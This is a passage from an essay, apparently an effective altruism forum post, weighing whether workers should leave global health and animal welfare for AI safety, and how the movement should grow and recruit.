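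Supporters of reallocation can accept all of this and still want people to move. Suppose that 1,100 people working on AI safety for ten years would cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives in expectation. On the same logarithmic assumption, the last worker to join would account for roughly 1,000 of those lives each year, and few people would choose better housing for 4,300 hens instead. But the percentage point is invented, while the number of hens can be checked by counting. If the true effect is a thousand times smaller, the choice is between one human life and better housing for 4,300 hens.

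Even if AI is the greatest risk, the next person may do more good working on another one. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI strategy at Coefficient Giving for years, puts the risk of existential catastrophe at about 20 to 30 per cent from AI and 1 to 3 per cent from biology. Yet in *Ajeya's Quick takes* (Ajeya, 2025), she suggested that a number of generalists should probably leave AI safety for biosecurity, because biosecurity is much more neglected and has more straightforward work to do.

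At the midpoint of each range, AI is 12.5 times as dangerous as biological threats. If the two fields differed only in risk and headcount, and AI safety had 1,100 people, the next person would do more good in biosecurity as long as it had fewer than about 90. Cotra's point about straightforward work raises that threshold. She wrote in October 2025, before this year's forecasts of faster AI progress, but those forecasts don't make biosecurity less neglected.

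### Losing the hedge

More data won't settle whether one human life outweighs better housing for 4,300 hens. Someone unsure of the answer faces moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what matters rather than about the facts.

Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) shows how much a comparison between causes can depend on the moral weight given to animals. GiveWell estimated at the time that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Coefficient Giving estimated that a dollar spent on corporate campaigns spared 200 hens from cages. If each hen gets two years that are 25 per cent better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life, at a cent each. On these figures, the campaigns are 10,000 times as cost-effective as the charity if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, 100 times as cost-effective if it matters a hundredth as much, and worthless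 if hens have no moral weight.

Averaging the views doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the unit. Suppose a donor thinks a person is equally likely to be worth 100 hens or a million. If the donor averages the value of a hen in human lives, a hen is worth about 0.005 of a person, so 200 hens equal one person. Averaging the value of a person in hens makes one person equal to about 500,000 hens, which is 2,500 times as many, even though the donor's beliefs are the same.

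Coefficient Giving responds by dividing its money among several worldviews, sets of moral and factual assumptions that each favour a different kind of giving. Its *Worldview Diversification* describes four, which centre on global health and wellbeing, catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. It mainly argues that these views may have no common scale, so nobody can say how much better one is than another. It acknowledges that this claim is controversial.

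Karnofsky also gives an argument that works even if a common scale exists. He guesses that in a cause such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and the best is five times as good as each of the others. Let 1 be the good that a tenth of the budget does under one of the other nine:

everything on the best: 2 × 5 = 10

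an equal split: 5 + (9 × 1) = 14

The equal split is better here, but it is worse if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. A donor can also split the money unequally. If every tenfold increase in funding doubles the good done, the ideal share for the best worldview is 53 per cent when it is five times as good as the others, 75 per cent when it is ten times as good and 99 per cent when it is a hundred times as good. People who agree that hedging is sensible can therefore disagree widely about how much to hedge.

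Investors diversify to avoid ruin, but this reason doesn't apply to charity, because a donor who backs the wrong cause does no good with that money and suffers no further penalty. Karnofsky accepts this but gives other reasons for spreading money across causes. One is that people with different values, before knowing who would be rich, might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money gives some to the others' causes. On his estimate of diminishing returns, the rich party would lose at most half of what it could have achieved, while the others would gain far more. Another reason is option value, since a funder that already has staff and contacts in a cause can expand quickly if it changes its mind.

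AI safety itself benefited from this policy. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls that he at first thought his colleagues' AI work was less important and tractable than they did. The organisation began funding AI safety in 2015, when the work seemed highly speculative, and in 2019 it gave $250,000 to a students' side project that became MATS. If it had put everything into the cause that looked best in 2012, much of today's AI safety field might not exist.

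The best reply is that the movement can hedge without every person in it doing so. Coefficient Giving itself thinks smaller donors, and those with more conviction, can sensibly concentrate on one area. A person with one career is in much the same position. But the movement stays hedged only if people reach different conclusions. If everyone follows the same advice into AI safety, the other causes will have money but too few people who know how to spend it. Short AI timelines weaken the argument from option value, since people who change their minds may not have time to act on it.

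### Who keeps asking the question?

Reardon worried in 2025 that the move to AI safety was changing how people think, and that people who focus on a means lose sight of the end. AI safety organisations were taking up more conventional questions to gain credibility, which they planned to use later against the gravest risks. He feared that by then they might have forgotten the plan or hired people who never shared it. More than once, he had met people who had finished BlueDot's course and seemed unaware that AI might threaten humanity's survival. He did not object to dropping the effective altruist label, which can make it harder to build alliances.

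He thinks other causes help to prevent this. Someone who has to explain why an AI project matters more than work on factory farming or child deaths must work out how the project reduces any serious risk. Reardon saw 80,000 Hours' decision to focus on AI as the clearest sign of the trend, because its core work had been comparing causes, and it now seemed to consider the comparison finished.

Arden Koehler, who was running the web programme at 80,000 Hours, shared several of his worries but rejected this account. She argued that every organisation has to choose some intermediate goal, and that choosing one is a form of prioritisation. It had previously aimed at career changes in general and now aimed at helping people make AI go well, but both were means of doing good. Its chief executive had recently spent several weeks comparing problems within AI, including AI-assisted coups, the welfare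 of digital minds and catastrophic misalignment. It would keep teaching readers on its website to think about scale and marginal value, even though this made the site more complicated and would put some readers off.

Koehler's examples show that 80,000 Hours was still asking which AI problem matters most. They are weaker evidence that it was still testing whether AI matters more than malaria or factory farming. The case for leaving those causes depends on that comparison.

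Ozzie Gooen reported on the EA Forum that Coefficient Giving had disbanded or restructured its team for comparing catastrophic risks in mid-2025 and moved most of its members elsewhere in the organisation. He had heard this second-hand and found no public announcement. Cotra's advice to leave AI safety for biosecurity came a few months later, so people inside the field were still willing to question where its staff should work. An organisation can't reopen its main decision every month and get much else done, but 80,000 Hours could publish what evidence would lead it to send people back to other causes.

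### Skills that stay behind

Bollard was only a couple of years out of law school when Coefficient Giving hired him in 2015, and it said publicly that it worried about his lack of experience. It estimates that its grants have since improved the lives of more than 3 billion farm animals, and that the reforms will help another 10 billion over the next ten years if they last. Berger uses Bollard's career to show how expertise compounds. The case is exceptional and was picked because it went well, but it suggests that a year or two of training could not replace what is lost when an experienced advocate leaves.

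Much of this expertise is so specific that it would be little help to an advocate who moved to AI policy. When Target said that cage-free eggs cost too much for families, Bollard compared its prices in two states. In Chicago, its cheapest cage-free eggs cost $1.70 a dozen more than its cheapest caged eggs. In Michigan, which bans caged eggs, it sold cage-free eggs at the same price as caged ones in Chicago. Producers' costs differed by only 19 cents a dozen.

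The people AI safety most wants are also hard for animal charities to replace. In the older *Effective animal advocacy bottlenecks surveys*, organisations had the most trouble filling posts in leadership, fundraising, and policy or legal work.

This loss is much smaller for beginners, who have few contacts to give up. Experienced people can reduce it by handing over their work gradually or staying on as advisers. Returning later, as Rodriguez suggests, helps less, because officials and company buyers change jobs, and a successor may have rebuilt the network by then.

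### Staying and planning for AI

Some people want to stay in their cause but change their plans to account for AI. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* criticises both sides for treating the choice as one between AI safety and everything else. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* applies a similar idea to animal welfare. Its suggestions include putting more weight on immediate results, trying to make AI systems or the people who control them care more about animals, and building the capacity to respond as AI changes the world.

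The first suggestion can change which campaign an advocate should choose. Suppose a corporate pledge would spare a million hens a year for ten years, starting next year. A new law would spare two million a year for ten years, but would start seven years later. The law spares twice as many hens if the world stays much as it is. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that AI makes both reforms irrelevant:

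pledge: 1 million × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰) = 5.9 million

law: 2 million × (0.9⁸ + 0.9⁹ + … + 0.9¹⁷) = 5.6 million

The pledge is now slightly better. At 20 per cent a year, it spares 3.6 million hens, while the law spares 1.5 million. An advocate can act on this without leaving animal welfare or learning much about AI.

Influencing AI companies requires more new knowledge. Bollard proposed in an older newsletter, *What could AI mean for animals?*, that these companies mention all sentient beings in their principles, train models to prefer answers that harm animals less, and refuse to sell to factory farms. He was pessimistic about the near term because the meat industry has been quick to adopt technology that raises output and slow to adopt technology that helps animals. For example, Microsoft's farm software helped one shrimp producer raise its output per acre by 50 per cent.

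*The future will be weirder than that* (2026) objects that animal advocates underestimate how much AI will change the world. Some of them expect the farm lobby to keep fighting cultivated meat after AGI arrives, but the essay argues that there is no reason to expect today's politics to still matter by then. This is a serious problem for plans about farming after AI transforms the world, but it doesn't count against the pledge, which does most of its good before then.

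In global health, adapting could mean using AI to deliver the same help. A software engineer at HealthLearn described its mobile courses, which teach nurses and midwives in Nigeria and Uganda simple practices such as starting breastfeeding straight after birth. The courses made little use of AI in early 2025, partly because staff designed them by hand to win approval from health agencies and nursing councils. Someone who knows those agencies could help introduce AI tutoring there sooner than an AI specialist could. Jacob Trefethen took up AI while staying in health. The OpenAI Foundation hired him from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on using AI to prevent and treat disease, as Berger mentions in Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

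A commenter on *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* pointed out that one person in global health can't be expected to predict how AI will change the world. The commenter wanted forecasters to work out the broad changes first. Health and animal charities could then share a few people who understand AI well, while most of their staff continued the work they know.

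## Does growing the movement bring in the people who are needed?

If other causes are to keep their staff, AI safety has to recruit people from outside the movement, which takes someone's time. The usual argument for spending that time is that recruitment is a multiplier, because one person's year of recruiting can lead several others to careers in AI safety.

*Lessons from a full time community builder part 1 of 4*, an early example from Effective Altruism London, credits a year's work by one full-time organiser with large changes in the behaviour of 18 people, at a cost of about £20,000, or £35,000 counting the salary the organiser gave up. But 12 of those changes were pledges to donate, which do little to help an employer who can't find staff. Another well-known estimate also measures donations. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) estimates that the organisation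 caused $6 of donations to highly effective charities for every $1 it spent.

*Building an Effective Altruism Community* gives another reason to recruit. People who have learnt to compare causes can move to new problems as priorities change, so they are useful even if today's ranking of causes is wrong. This flexibility is worth less to someone who is already sure that AI matters most.

### How much growth can one recruit cause?

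Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, assumes that members bring in most new members, so an extra member today makes all later growth happen slightly sooner. If the movement will eventually level off, his calculation amounts to

years of work gained per recruit = (eventual size − current size) ÷ people joining per year

He imagines a movement of 10,000 people that gains ten a day and will level off at 100,000. In that case, one more recruit is worth about 25 years of work. The figure is under three years if the movement will level off at 20,000, and more than 2,500 years if it will reach 10 million. He thinks simply counting new members overstates the benefit, because some were already close to joining.

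Most of this benefit takes decades to arrive. Suppose a recruit brings in others, who recruit in turn, so that the group grows by 20 per cent a year. Over 20 years, the group does about 205 years of work, ten times what the first recruit could do alone. Over five years, it does only about eight, compared with the first recruit's own five. So if AI timelines are short, most of the extra work from recruiting is lost.

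Cotton-Barratt also warns that an extra member matters much less if growth comes from something other than the members. This now seems to be happening in at least one country. EA Netherlands hired an agency to advertise its introductory course. Almost none of the applicants came through Instagram in early 2024, but 57 to 73 per cent did by mid-2025. Growth of this kind depends more on the advertising budget than on the number of members.

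His 2015 guesses about the movement's size look too high so far. He supposed that it had 3,000 people and was gaining ten a day, which would have brought it to about 25,000 by 2021. Todd estimated that it had 7,400 active members that year, though they may not have counted the same people.

In a foreword added in 2017, Cotton-Barratt wrote that he had left out the effort of coordination. Members of a larger movement spend more time keeping each other informed, so doubling its size may produce much less than double the value. For some problems, the ideal might be a small community that includes most of the people well placed to help and few others.

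### Can a movement grow too fast?

The 2015 model describes people by how much they know about a movement and how favourably they see it. Publicity mainly increases awareness, while what Cotton-Barratt calls advocacy mainly improves opinions. If nearly everyone who learns about the movement will join, publicity is usually better because it speeds up growth. If the public will stay divided, a bad impression can permanently reduce the number who join.

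In his example, a movement of 10,000 people is growing towards a million, and a controversial stunt would bring in 300 people immediately but put off 1 per cent of potential supporters. The stunt brings growth forward by a month but reduces the movement's eventual size by 10,000 people. Counting the 20 years after growth levels off, the movement loses more than twice as much work as it gains.

The Centre for Effective Altruism also worried that outreach could distort its ideas. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, Vaughan (2017) compares careless outreach to the party game in which a whispered message gets garbled as it passes down a line of players. Vaughan judges a way of spreading ideas by how many ideas it can carry, how much detail it allows, whether the setting helps people change their minds, and whether the speaker gets feedback. A political argument on Twitter fails on all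 four, while a long conversation does well. The cautionary example was earning to give, a heavily qualified argument that newspapers reduced to advice to join Wall Street. The Centre moved away from the mass media towards books, podcasts and in-person meetings.

Fast growth could also change the movement's aims. The EA Forum's *Value of movement growth* warns that a large influx of people with particular priorities might slowly shift everyone else's work toward those priorities.

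*Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, by someone who has trained more than 500 activists, accepts that books and conversations convey ideas better than social media. But it argues that if the movement stays off social media, other people will describe it there, often less accurately, and newcomers will see the distorted version first.

At EA Netherlands, the share of course applicants who had never engaged with effective altruism's ideas rose from 41 to 64 per cent as the advertising took effect. Applicants' average score for altruism rose from 5.44 to 5.96, and their average score for caring about effectiveness rose from 5.11 to 5.68. This suggests that advertising can reach people who already have suitable values. However, they seem to like the course less. Its net recommendation score, which subtracts critics from enthusiasts, fell from +62 in 2024 to +38 in January 2026.

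### What is a recruit worth?

In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum to put a price on new staff and new members. The respondents had 30 minutes for a long survey, and many found these questions hard. Two later said they had felt rushed. The organisers had also focused on branding and funding decisions when choosing attendees, so the group may not have been typical of the movement's leaders.

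| What respondents valued | Junior (mean) | Senior (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation's first choice for a job over its second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Filling the job compared with leaving it empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| A person of the same potential joining the movement | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

The top row measures replaceability as the extra money an employer would need to accept the runner-up. The middle row shows what having anyone suitable at all is worth to the employer. The bottom row's figures are so much larger partly because they cover a person's whole lifetime and the benefit to the entire movement.

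These figures are all means, which are higher than the typical answer because a few respondents gave very high numbers. If nine people say $100,000 and one says $10 million, the mean is $1.09 million but the median is $100,000. Answers to each question typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Rethink Priorities prefers means for estimating the total value of many recruits, but this means the result can depend on one or two hurried guesses. The median value of a junior second choice was only $95,000, which might barely cover the cost of employing that person.

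A commenter thought the survey's lifetime figures were implausible. A senior recruit's value of $7.31 million was 16 times the advantage of hiring a first choice over a second. At ten years per job, the recruit would need 160 years to provide that much value. David Moss, one of the survey's authors, replied that it was better to compare the first choice with an empty post, which gives a ratio of about five. The commenter answered that, apart from a few senior roles, the usual alternative is a slightly weaker candidate. The commenter's comparison seems right for junior posts with hundreds of good applicants, and Moss's for senior posts that employers can't fill.

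Even if respondents priced recruits correctly, they did not estimate how likely a project is to add one. On their average figures, a 10 per cent chance of adding one junior recruit would seem to justify a budget of $200,000, but a project whose recruits would all have joined anyway is worth nothing. Rethink Priorities adds that the same money might do more good elsewhere. Many respondents also worked for organisations that build the movement, which gave them a reason to value recruits highly. Moss suspected that, if the figures were misleading, respondents were more likely to have given socially acceptable answers than to have been confused.

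### The Centre for Effective Altruism's growth in 2025

After moderate declines in 2023 and 2024, participation in the Centre's programmes grew by 20 to 25 per cent at every level in 2025, against targets of 7.5 to 10 per cent. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, report these approximate numbers:

| Level | Typical evidence | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Clicking a newsletter link or viewing three pages of the website | 47,000 | 58,000 |
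| Actively involved | Attending a regional conference or finishing a course | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Committing to impact | Attending EA Global, the movement's main conference | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| Making an impact | Holding a high-impact job after taking part in the previous three years | 2,250 | 2,700 |

The Centre's spending rose by only 0.4 per cent on a comparable basis. Its chief executive and chief of staff, Zach and Oscar (2026), set a growth goal of 10 to 15 per cent for 2026, deliberately lower than the 2025 result, to allow time to prepare for faster growth from 2027. The newsletter had almost 64,000 subscribers by February 2026, but fewer than 15,000 people clicked a link in it during 2025.

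These figures show that the Centre reached more people, but the movement may have grown more slowly. The Centre counts participants afresh each year, so a long-standing member who missed EA Global in 2024 and returned in 2025 adds to the measured growth. Attendance rose by 28 per cent partly because the Centre moved its East Coast conference to New York and sent more emails. Over the same period, the number of people who logged in to the EA Forum rose by 1 per cent. The clearest sign of new interest is at the groups in the Centre's pilot university programme, where the number of people who completed introductory fellowships rose from 113 to 235.

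The Centre identifies people's jobs, which matter most here, from public LinkedIn profiles. It had to extrapolate the total for 2025 because of a problem with its data supplier in November. About 70 per cent of the increase, or some 315 people, came from past participants who found high-impact jobs. The rest already had such jobs and took part for the first time. Li and colleagues do not claim that the Centre caused these moves.

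The rise in jobs also can't have come from 2025's growth in participation, because people were counted for that year only if they had taken part between 2022 and 2024. The Centre's best guess is that the number of job-holders grew by about 20 per cent in 2024 too, while participation was falling. If participation leads to jobs, the declines of 2023 and 2024 may still limit the number of job-holders, and the benefits of 2025's growth will come later.

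The Centre spent $21.8 million on its operations in 2025. At the survey's average value of $2.04 million per junior-level career, it would need to cause 11 such careers a year to justify that spending. But if each recruit only replaced a slightly weaker candidate in one job, an improvement worth $88,737, it would need about 246 recruits. Whether the spending is justified therefore depends on how many of the 315 would have found their jobs without the Centre, and on who would otherwise have filled those jobs. Rory Fenton, who joined in January 2026 to build up the Centre's evaluations, says that measuring its effect on careers and donations is a top priority.

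### Do people who take part change careers?

One way to find out is to offer help to a random selection of applicants and track all of them, including those not selected. Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work in animal charities, ran two such trials and reported the results in *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions*. One trial tested a one-hour advice call and the other a nine-week online course. Of the 134 people who applied for a call, 68 were invited to one. Of the 321 who applied for the course, 161 received a place, but only 42 finished the whole course.

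Six months after applying, people who had received an offer generally scored higher than the control groups on measures of progress such as career plans, though their attitudes had hardly changed. But more people in the control groups had stopped answering, so the remaining respondents may no longer have been comparable. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data and found effects of similar size, none of them statistically significant. A check of LinkedIn profiles, which avoids the dropout problem, also looked promising, but it covered only 7.5 to 13 months after people applied, which is probably too short for most career changes.

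These trials are the best available evidence on this question, and they suggest a small benefit but don't establish one. They also tested help for people who had already applied for careers advice and were probably easier to influence than newsletter readers.

Animal Advocacy Careers has tried to estimate how many jobs its work really adds. One unit in its estimate equals making a top candidate appear "out of nowhere" and take an average job in an effective animal charity. By 2022, it had credited its course with five of these units (Animal Advocacy Careers, 2022). Over its first five years, it filled 105 roles through all its programmes. The two numbers cover different periods and services, so they don't give a success rate, but a funder who counted every filled role as a new career would probably overestimate the organisation's effect.

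EA Netherlands paid an outside research firm to interview 24 people who had used its services. The interviewers did not know which organisation they were evaluating and asked only what had influenced people's lives. EA Netherlands says this study and its own case histories both point to its shared office and network of organisers as especially important. It estimates that about 86 of roughly 750 active members are in high-impact work or give substantial amounts. It reached many more newcomers in 2025, but it is too early to know how many of them will do either.

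### Which causes gain?

Supporters of expansion might hope that newcomers will fill posts in neglected causes while existing members move to AI. A 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists suggests that this will happen only in part. Pedersen and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, compared highly engaged respondents with everyone else:

| Preferred share of the movement's resources | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
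|---|---|---|
| Long-term causes, including catastrophic risks | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Near-term causes that help people | 29.6% | 45.8% |

Highly engaged people also gave higher priority to animal welfare. Once Pedersen and Moss controlled for engagement, people's years in the movement made little difference to their priorities. So newcomers who become deeply involved probably end up with much the same priorities as existing members. People may change their minds as they learn more, or those who care most about global health may be less likely to stay. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. It also measured preferences rather than jobs.

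This is encouraging for animal welfare, where the workforce is small. It gives people in global health less reason to expect replacements. AI safety will get more applicants, but many will want junior posts that already have too many candidates.

EA Netherlands gives six examples of what its members went on to do, chosen to show a range. Three went into AI safety, one is founding an animal charity, one joined the staff of an effective altruist organisation, and one kept a policy job at the Dutch central bank and began donating. One of the AI researchers said he probably wouldn't have switched without the community, because there were few junior posts in the Netherlands. The outside interviewers also found that people were anxious about crowded job markets in the movement's causes. Todd (2024) reports in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* that AI safety had grown partly through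 newcomers and partly through organisations shifting their effort from other work, so not all of its growth can count as expansion.

Growth may also bring in people with the wrong skills. Respondents at the 2024 forum most wanted leaders and strategists, and the median respondent rated outreach to current policymakers as five times as valuable as outreach to undergraduates at leading universities. The Centre wanted a communications team of seven by the end of 2025 but had three, despite making five hires. It blamed this partly on how few people have the right skills, values and knowledge of the movement. A 25 per cent increase in participants did not end this shortage within the year. EA Netherlands may be better placed to help, since its advertising increasingly reaches mid-career professionals.

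Which causes recruits choose also affects whether supporters of different causes should fund growth together. In an example from *Building an Effective Altruism Community*, Alice cares most about poverty and Bob about animals. Each thinks a dollar spent on the movement does 60 per cent as much for their cause as a dollar spent on it directly. If each gives a dollar to the movement, each cause gets the equivalent of $1.20 in direct funding, compared with $1 if they gave separately. But suppose most recruits choose Bob's cause, so that a dollar spent on the movement does 90 per cent as much for animals and only 30 per cent as much for poverty. Their two dollars are then worth only $0.60 to Alice's cause, so she should fund poverty work directly.

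### Recruiting recruiters

A movement that values recruits this highly may direct too many of them into recruitment. Wildeford (2015), in *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it*, recalled joking at college about a "Club Club", whose members would only recruit more members. He also distrusted long chains of indirect work. For example, a donor might pay someone to find mentors, who would advise student groups, which would recruit students, who would later give to charity. If a plan has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of working, the plan has only about a one-in-three chance of success. Wildeford wanted people to examine plans more closely the more steps they had, and he aimed to split his own donations equally between movement-building and direct help.

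*Building an Effective Altruism Community* discusses the same worry. It accepts that a movement has to balance recruitment against direct work, and that at some point money will do more good elsewhere. But it argues that an extra dollar for recruitment is promising because recruitment gets so little money. By its count, only 25 to 100 people worked full time on building the movement in 2016. Respondents at the 2024 forum would have given this work about a tenth of the movement's resources, so they did not want a movement that exists only to recruit. The Centre's staff grew from 42 to 66 in 2025, but 13 of the new employees transferred from related organisations.

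Recruiters also need to know when to stop. Suppose a recruiter gains one person every two years, who needs three years to become useful and is then 60 per cent as productive as the recruiter. With T years left, a year of recruiting beats a year of direct work only if

0.5 × 0.6 × (T − 3) > 1

so T must be more than about 6.3 years. A programme that gains three people per staff-year could sensibly continue until about three and a half years remain.

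Direct work can also bring people in. Wildeford points out that GiveWell attracted many donors by doing good research, with little marketing. Cotton-Barratt thinks visible, credible work matters especially for recruitment in fields without a proven record, such as AI safety in 2015. Moving experienced people out of global health or animal welfare could therefore make recruitment harder, because their successes help draw newcomers to the movement.

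## Should AI safety recruit through effective altruism or directly?

People who join effective altruism through the Centre for Effective Altruism or EA Netherlands learn the movement's ideas before they choose a cause. A student might join a university group to talk about global poverty, spend a term comparing causes and then decide to work on AI. AI safety can also recruit directly from computer science, policy or security. A bank engineer who worries that criminals will steal a powerful AI model can apply to an AI company's security team without comparing causes first. If the field recruited more people this way, it would need to take fewer from other causes.

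### The case for recruiting directly

Recruiters can lose newcomers at each idea they have to accept on the way to a job. *Effective Altruism as Coordination & Field Incubation*, an essay from 2022, describes a chain that runs from effective altruism to longtermism, then to existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, and finally to biosecurity. If 70 per cent of listeners accept each of the four steps, only 24 per cent reach the end. The real loss is probably smaller, because people who accept one step are more likely to accept the next. The essay recommends connecting people directly to a field and giving each field its own equivalent of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

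*EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023) makes the fullest argument for this approach. Zabel led the Coefficient Giving team that funded the growth of the longtermist community, though she was giving her own view. She thinks that anyone who believes a catastrophe is likely and close already has enough reason to help prevent it, since they and their families might die. They don't need to care about people in the far future or enjoy calculating expected value. If recruiters insist on those ideas, capable people who find them too philosophical may politely agree and then do something else.

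Zabel asks readers to imagine waking up with no memory of effective altruism and learning that AI might soon threaten everyone. She doubts they would decide that the best way to get help was to teach people effective altruism first. She suspects her colleagues favour that route partly because they took it themselves and like the people it attracts. It made more sense ten years earlier, because AI risk seemed remote and few outsiders would have taken it seriously without the philosophy. She expected it to look increasingly convoluted if AI timelines became very short, as many now think they have.

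She also worries that some students may feel misled if a group invites them to explore how to do good while fairly confident that they should end up in AI safety. People with different priorities also get in each other's way. Someone who studies the suffering of wild insects wants to discuss strange ideas freely, while someone who advises the US government needs to look respectable.

In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, Barnes (2023) thinks separation could be good for both sides. AI safety would grow among AI and machine learning researchers, while effective altruism would grow in other causes and as a movement. Effective altruists would then be one group among many in AI safety, as they already are in global health. Barnes was very uncertain about this, but the comments on the post contain some evidence for it. One commenter had met somebody at a 2023 conference who finished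 an AI safety fellowship before realising that effective altruists discussed AI safety there. Another had talked to global health workers who were no longer sure the movement's conferences were for them. Those workers have plenty of other places to go, since the second commenter estimated that effective altruists spent $400 million on global health in 2021, compared with nearly $70 billion in development assistance for health worldwide.

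Neither writer wanted to abandon the broader route. Zabel proposed moving a moderate share of recruiting effort away from it for a few years. By November 2023, several organisations had stopped describing their work as longtermist and instead described it as reducing global catastrophic risks. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, was mildly against the change. He thought it might bring in more resources but harm other longtermist work and the community's habits of reasoning. A researcher at Giving What We Can, which had made the change, replied that arguments like Zabel's, rather than public relations, had persuaded the organisation to choose a label that suited people with any motivation.

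### What people gain from comparing causes

Ollie Base, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied to Zabel with a thought experiment. Suppose effective altruists in the early 2010s had decided their principles were too complicated and had simply told people that the best charities are extremely effective. They would have recruited donors, but might have taken much longer to notice AI risk. He expected the movement's priorities to keep changing.

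To see what this flexibility is worth, suppose a career lasts ten years and there is a 30 per cent chance that, halfway through, another problem turns out to matter far more. Someone willing to switch still does ten useful years of work. Someone who cares only about AI does five in that case, and 8.5 on average. On these invented numbers, recruiting directly is better if the same effort brings in over 18 per cent more people. Short timelines leave less time for priorities to change, so they make flexibility worth less. The example also assumes that everyone who takes the broader route starts in AI safety. If only half do, the field gets half as many people for its money, and other causes get the rest.

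Jelle Donders, another commenter, argued that recruits who came for AI, unlike those looking for the most important problem, have no particular reason to keep asking whether AI is still that problem. Donders feared that a field full of such people could become dogmatic. The BlueDot graduates Reardon met suggest the opposite danger, that people who come for AI may miss the main reason to worry about it. Zabel also mentions the risk that goals may diverge. If the welfare of digital minds came to conflict with making AI safe, people who had joined only to protect humanity might be less useful by effective altruists' standards.

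Global health and animal welfare may also attract people whom a warning about AI would put off. Zabel accepts that helping the global poor makes the movement more likeable and gives it a stronger record. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP at a conference in October 2026 that the movement's turn to AI had put him off at first, but that he had been "totally wrong". His first reaction fits the 2024 survey of effective altruists, in which less engaged members leaned more towards causes that help people now.

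Zabel herself provides the best evidence for the broader route. She was surprised by how many people doing valuable work on existential risks had come through effective altruism, even allowing for how much recruiting the movement had done. She knew of relatively few full-time workers who had joined because of the risks alone, though this was less true in 2023 than in 2022. Nick Laing, a commenter, expected that many people would agree with a bare warning about extinction but few would devote their lives to preventing it, because lasting movements have a developed philosophy. He suggested somebody test this without taking people from effective altruism.

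The field has since tested this to some extent. Thousands of people now apply to AI safety fellowships, and they want to do more than agree that the work matters. But application numbers don't show how many of them came through effective altruism, or whether those who did stay longer than those who didn't.

### What experts and leaders wanted

In 2023 the organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research, but only 19 answered. According to Justen, Base and Li, who ran the survey, respondents most wanted information-security specialists, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. Many also wanted senior people, including policymakers with technical knowledge. These answers support direct recruitment, because a mid-career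 security specialist is unlikely to join a student discussion group.

Most of the experts thought organisations using the effective altruism label should generally drop it if they want to contribute to AI safety. But most also thought contact with the movement improves people's AI safety work, for example by helping them reason and prioritise well. A few said it could harm the work by giving people a bad reputation or steering promising researchers towards abstract questions. The experts thought colleagues outside the movement were evenly split between liking and disliking it.

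Justen and colleagues warn that the Centre for Effective Altruism, where they worked, is less likely to know experts who think the movement makes people's work worse. The experts' favourable answers are therefore weaker evidence than their advice to drop the label, because they had reason to be friendly to the movement. They disagreed most about how much of the movement's money and staff should go to AI safety. When asked to assume that the share was already 30 per cent, they gave ideal shares from about 20 to 100 per cent.

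That summer, 41 of the forum's 45 invitees answered similar questions on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). On average, they agreed that AI safety should include many more people who are not effective altruists (5.7), that the top 20 universities should have separate student groups for AI safety and effective altruism (5.4), and that most AI safety outreach should be done without effective altruist ideas (5.4). They also agreed that most outreach for effective altruism should mention AI safety (5.6). These views are consistent, because one can believe both that a computer science student should be able to learn about AI risk without the philosophy and that a student who joins for the philosophy should hear about AI.

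The 25 people at the 2024 forum broadly agreed with all of this, most strongly with including outsiders. Rethink Priorities found a clear change on only one statement, that the movement should promote AI safety more than its other ideas. Leaders were divided on it in 2023 and leaned slightly against it in 2024, when their average answer was more than one point lower.

A fall this large would be very unlikely if both groups were random samples of people with the same views (p = 0.002). But the organisers chose whom to invite, so the fall doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The branding and funding specialists at the 2024 forum may have had more reason to worry about tying the movement to a single cause. With samples this small, the surveys would have missed modest changes on the other statements.

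### Student groups and fellowships

Much recruitment for AI safety now bypasses the philosophy of effective altruism. Applicants to technical fellowships don't need to have studied it. In policy, the Horizon Institute has placed fellows in US government offices.

Irreplaceable, a campaign that started in August 2026, recruits students as protesters rather than researchers. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that it planned walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October and offered organisers $2,000 a week to coordinate about a dozen campuses each. The article is hostile and treats the campaign as an arm of effective altruism, partly because one of the campaign's strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety. But the campaign's founders include veterans of the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org, so AI campaigns can evidently find experienced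 organisers in other movements, as Zurek's critics said.

Effective altruist groups also still lead students to AI. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), an article about students who want to save humanity from AI, describes the first general meeting of a revived group at the University of Pennsylvania. Reardon, who remembers the large university groups of 2022, has started a project to revive in-person groups.

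Separate groups need twice as many organisers. A leading university can probably find enough, but a smaller one might end up with two weak groups instead of one good one. This may be why most of the 2023 experts wanted separate groups at the top 20 universities but were unsure about the top 100.

### The political cost in 2026

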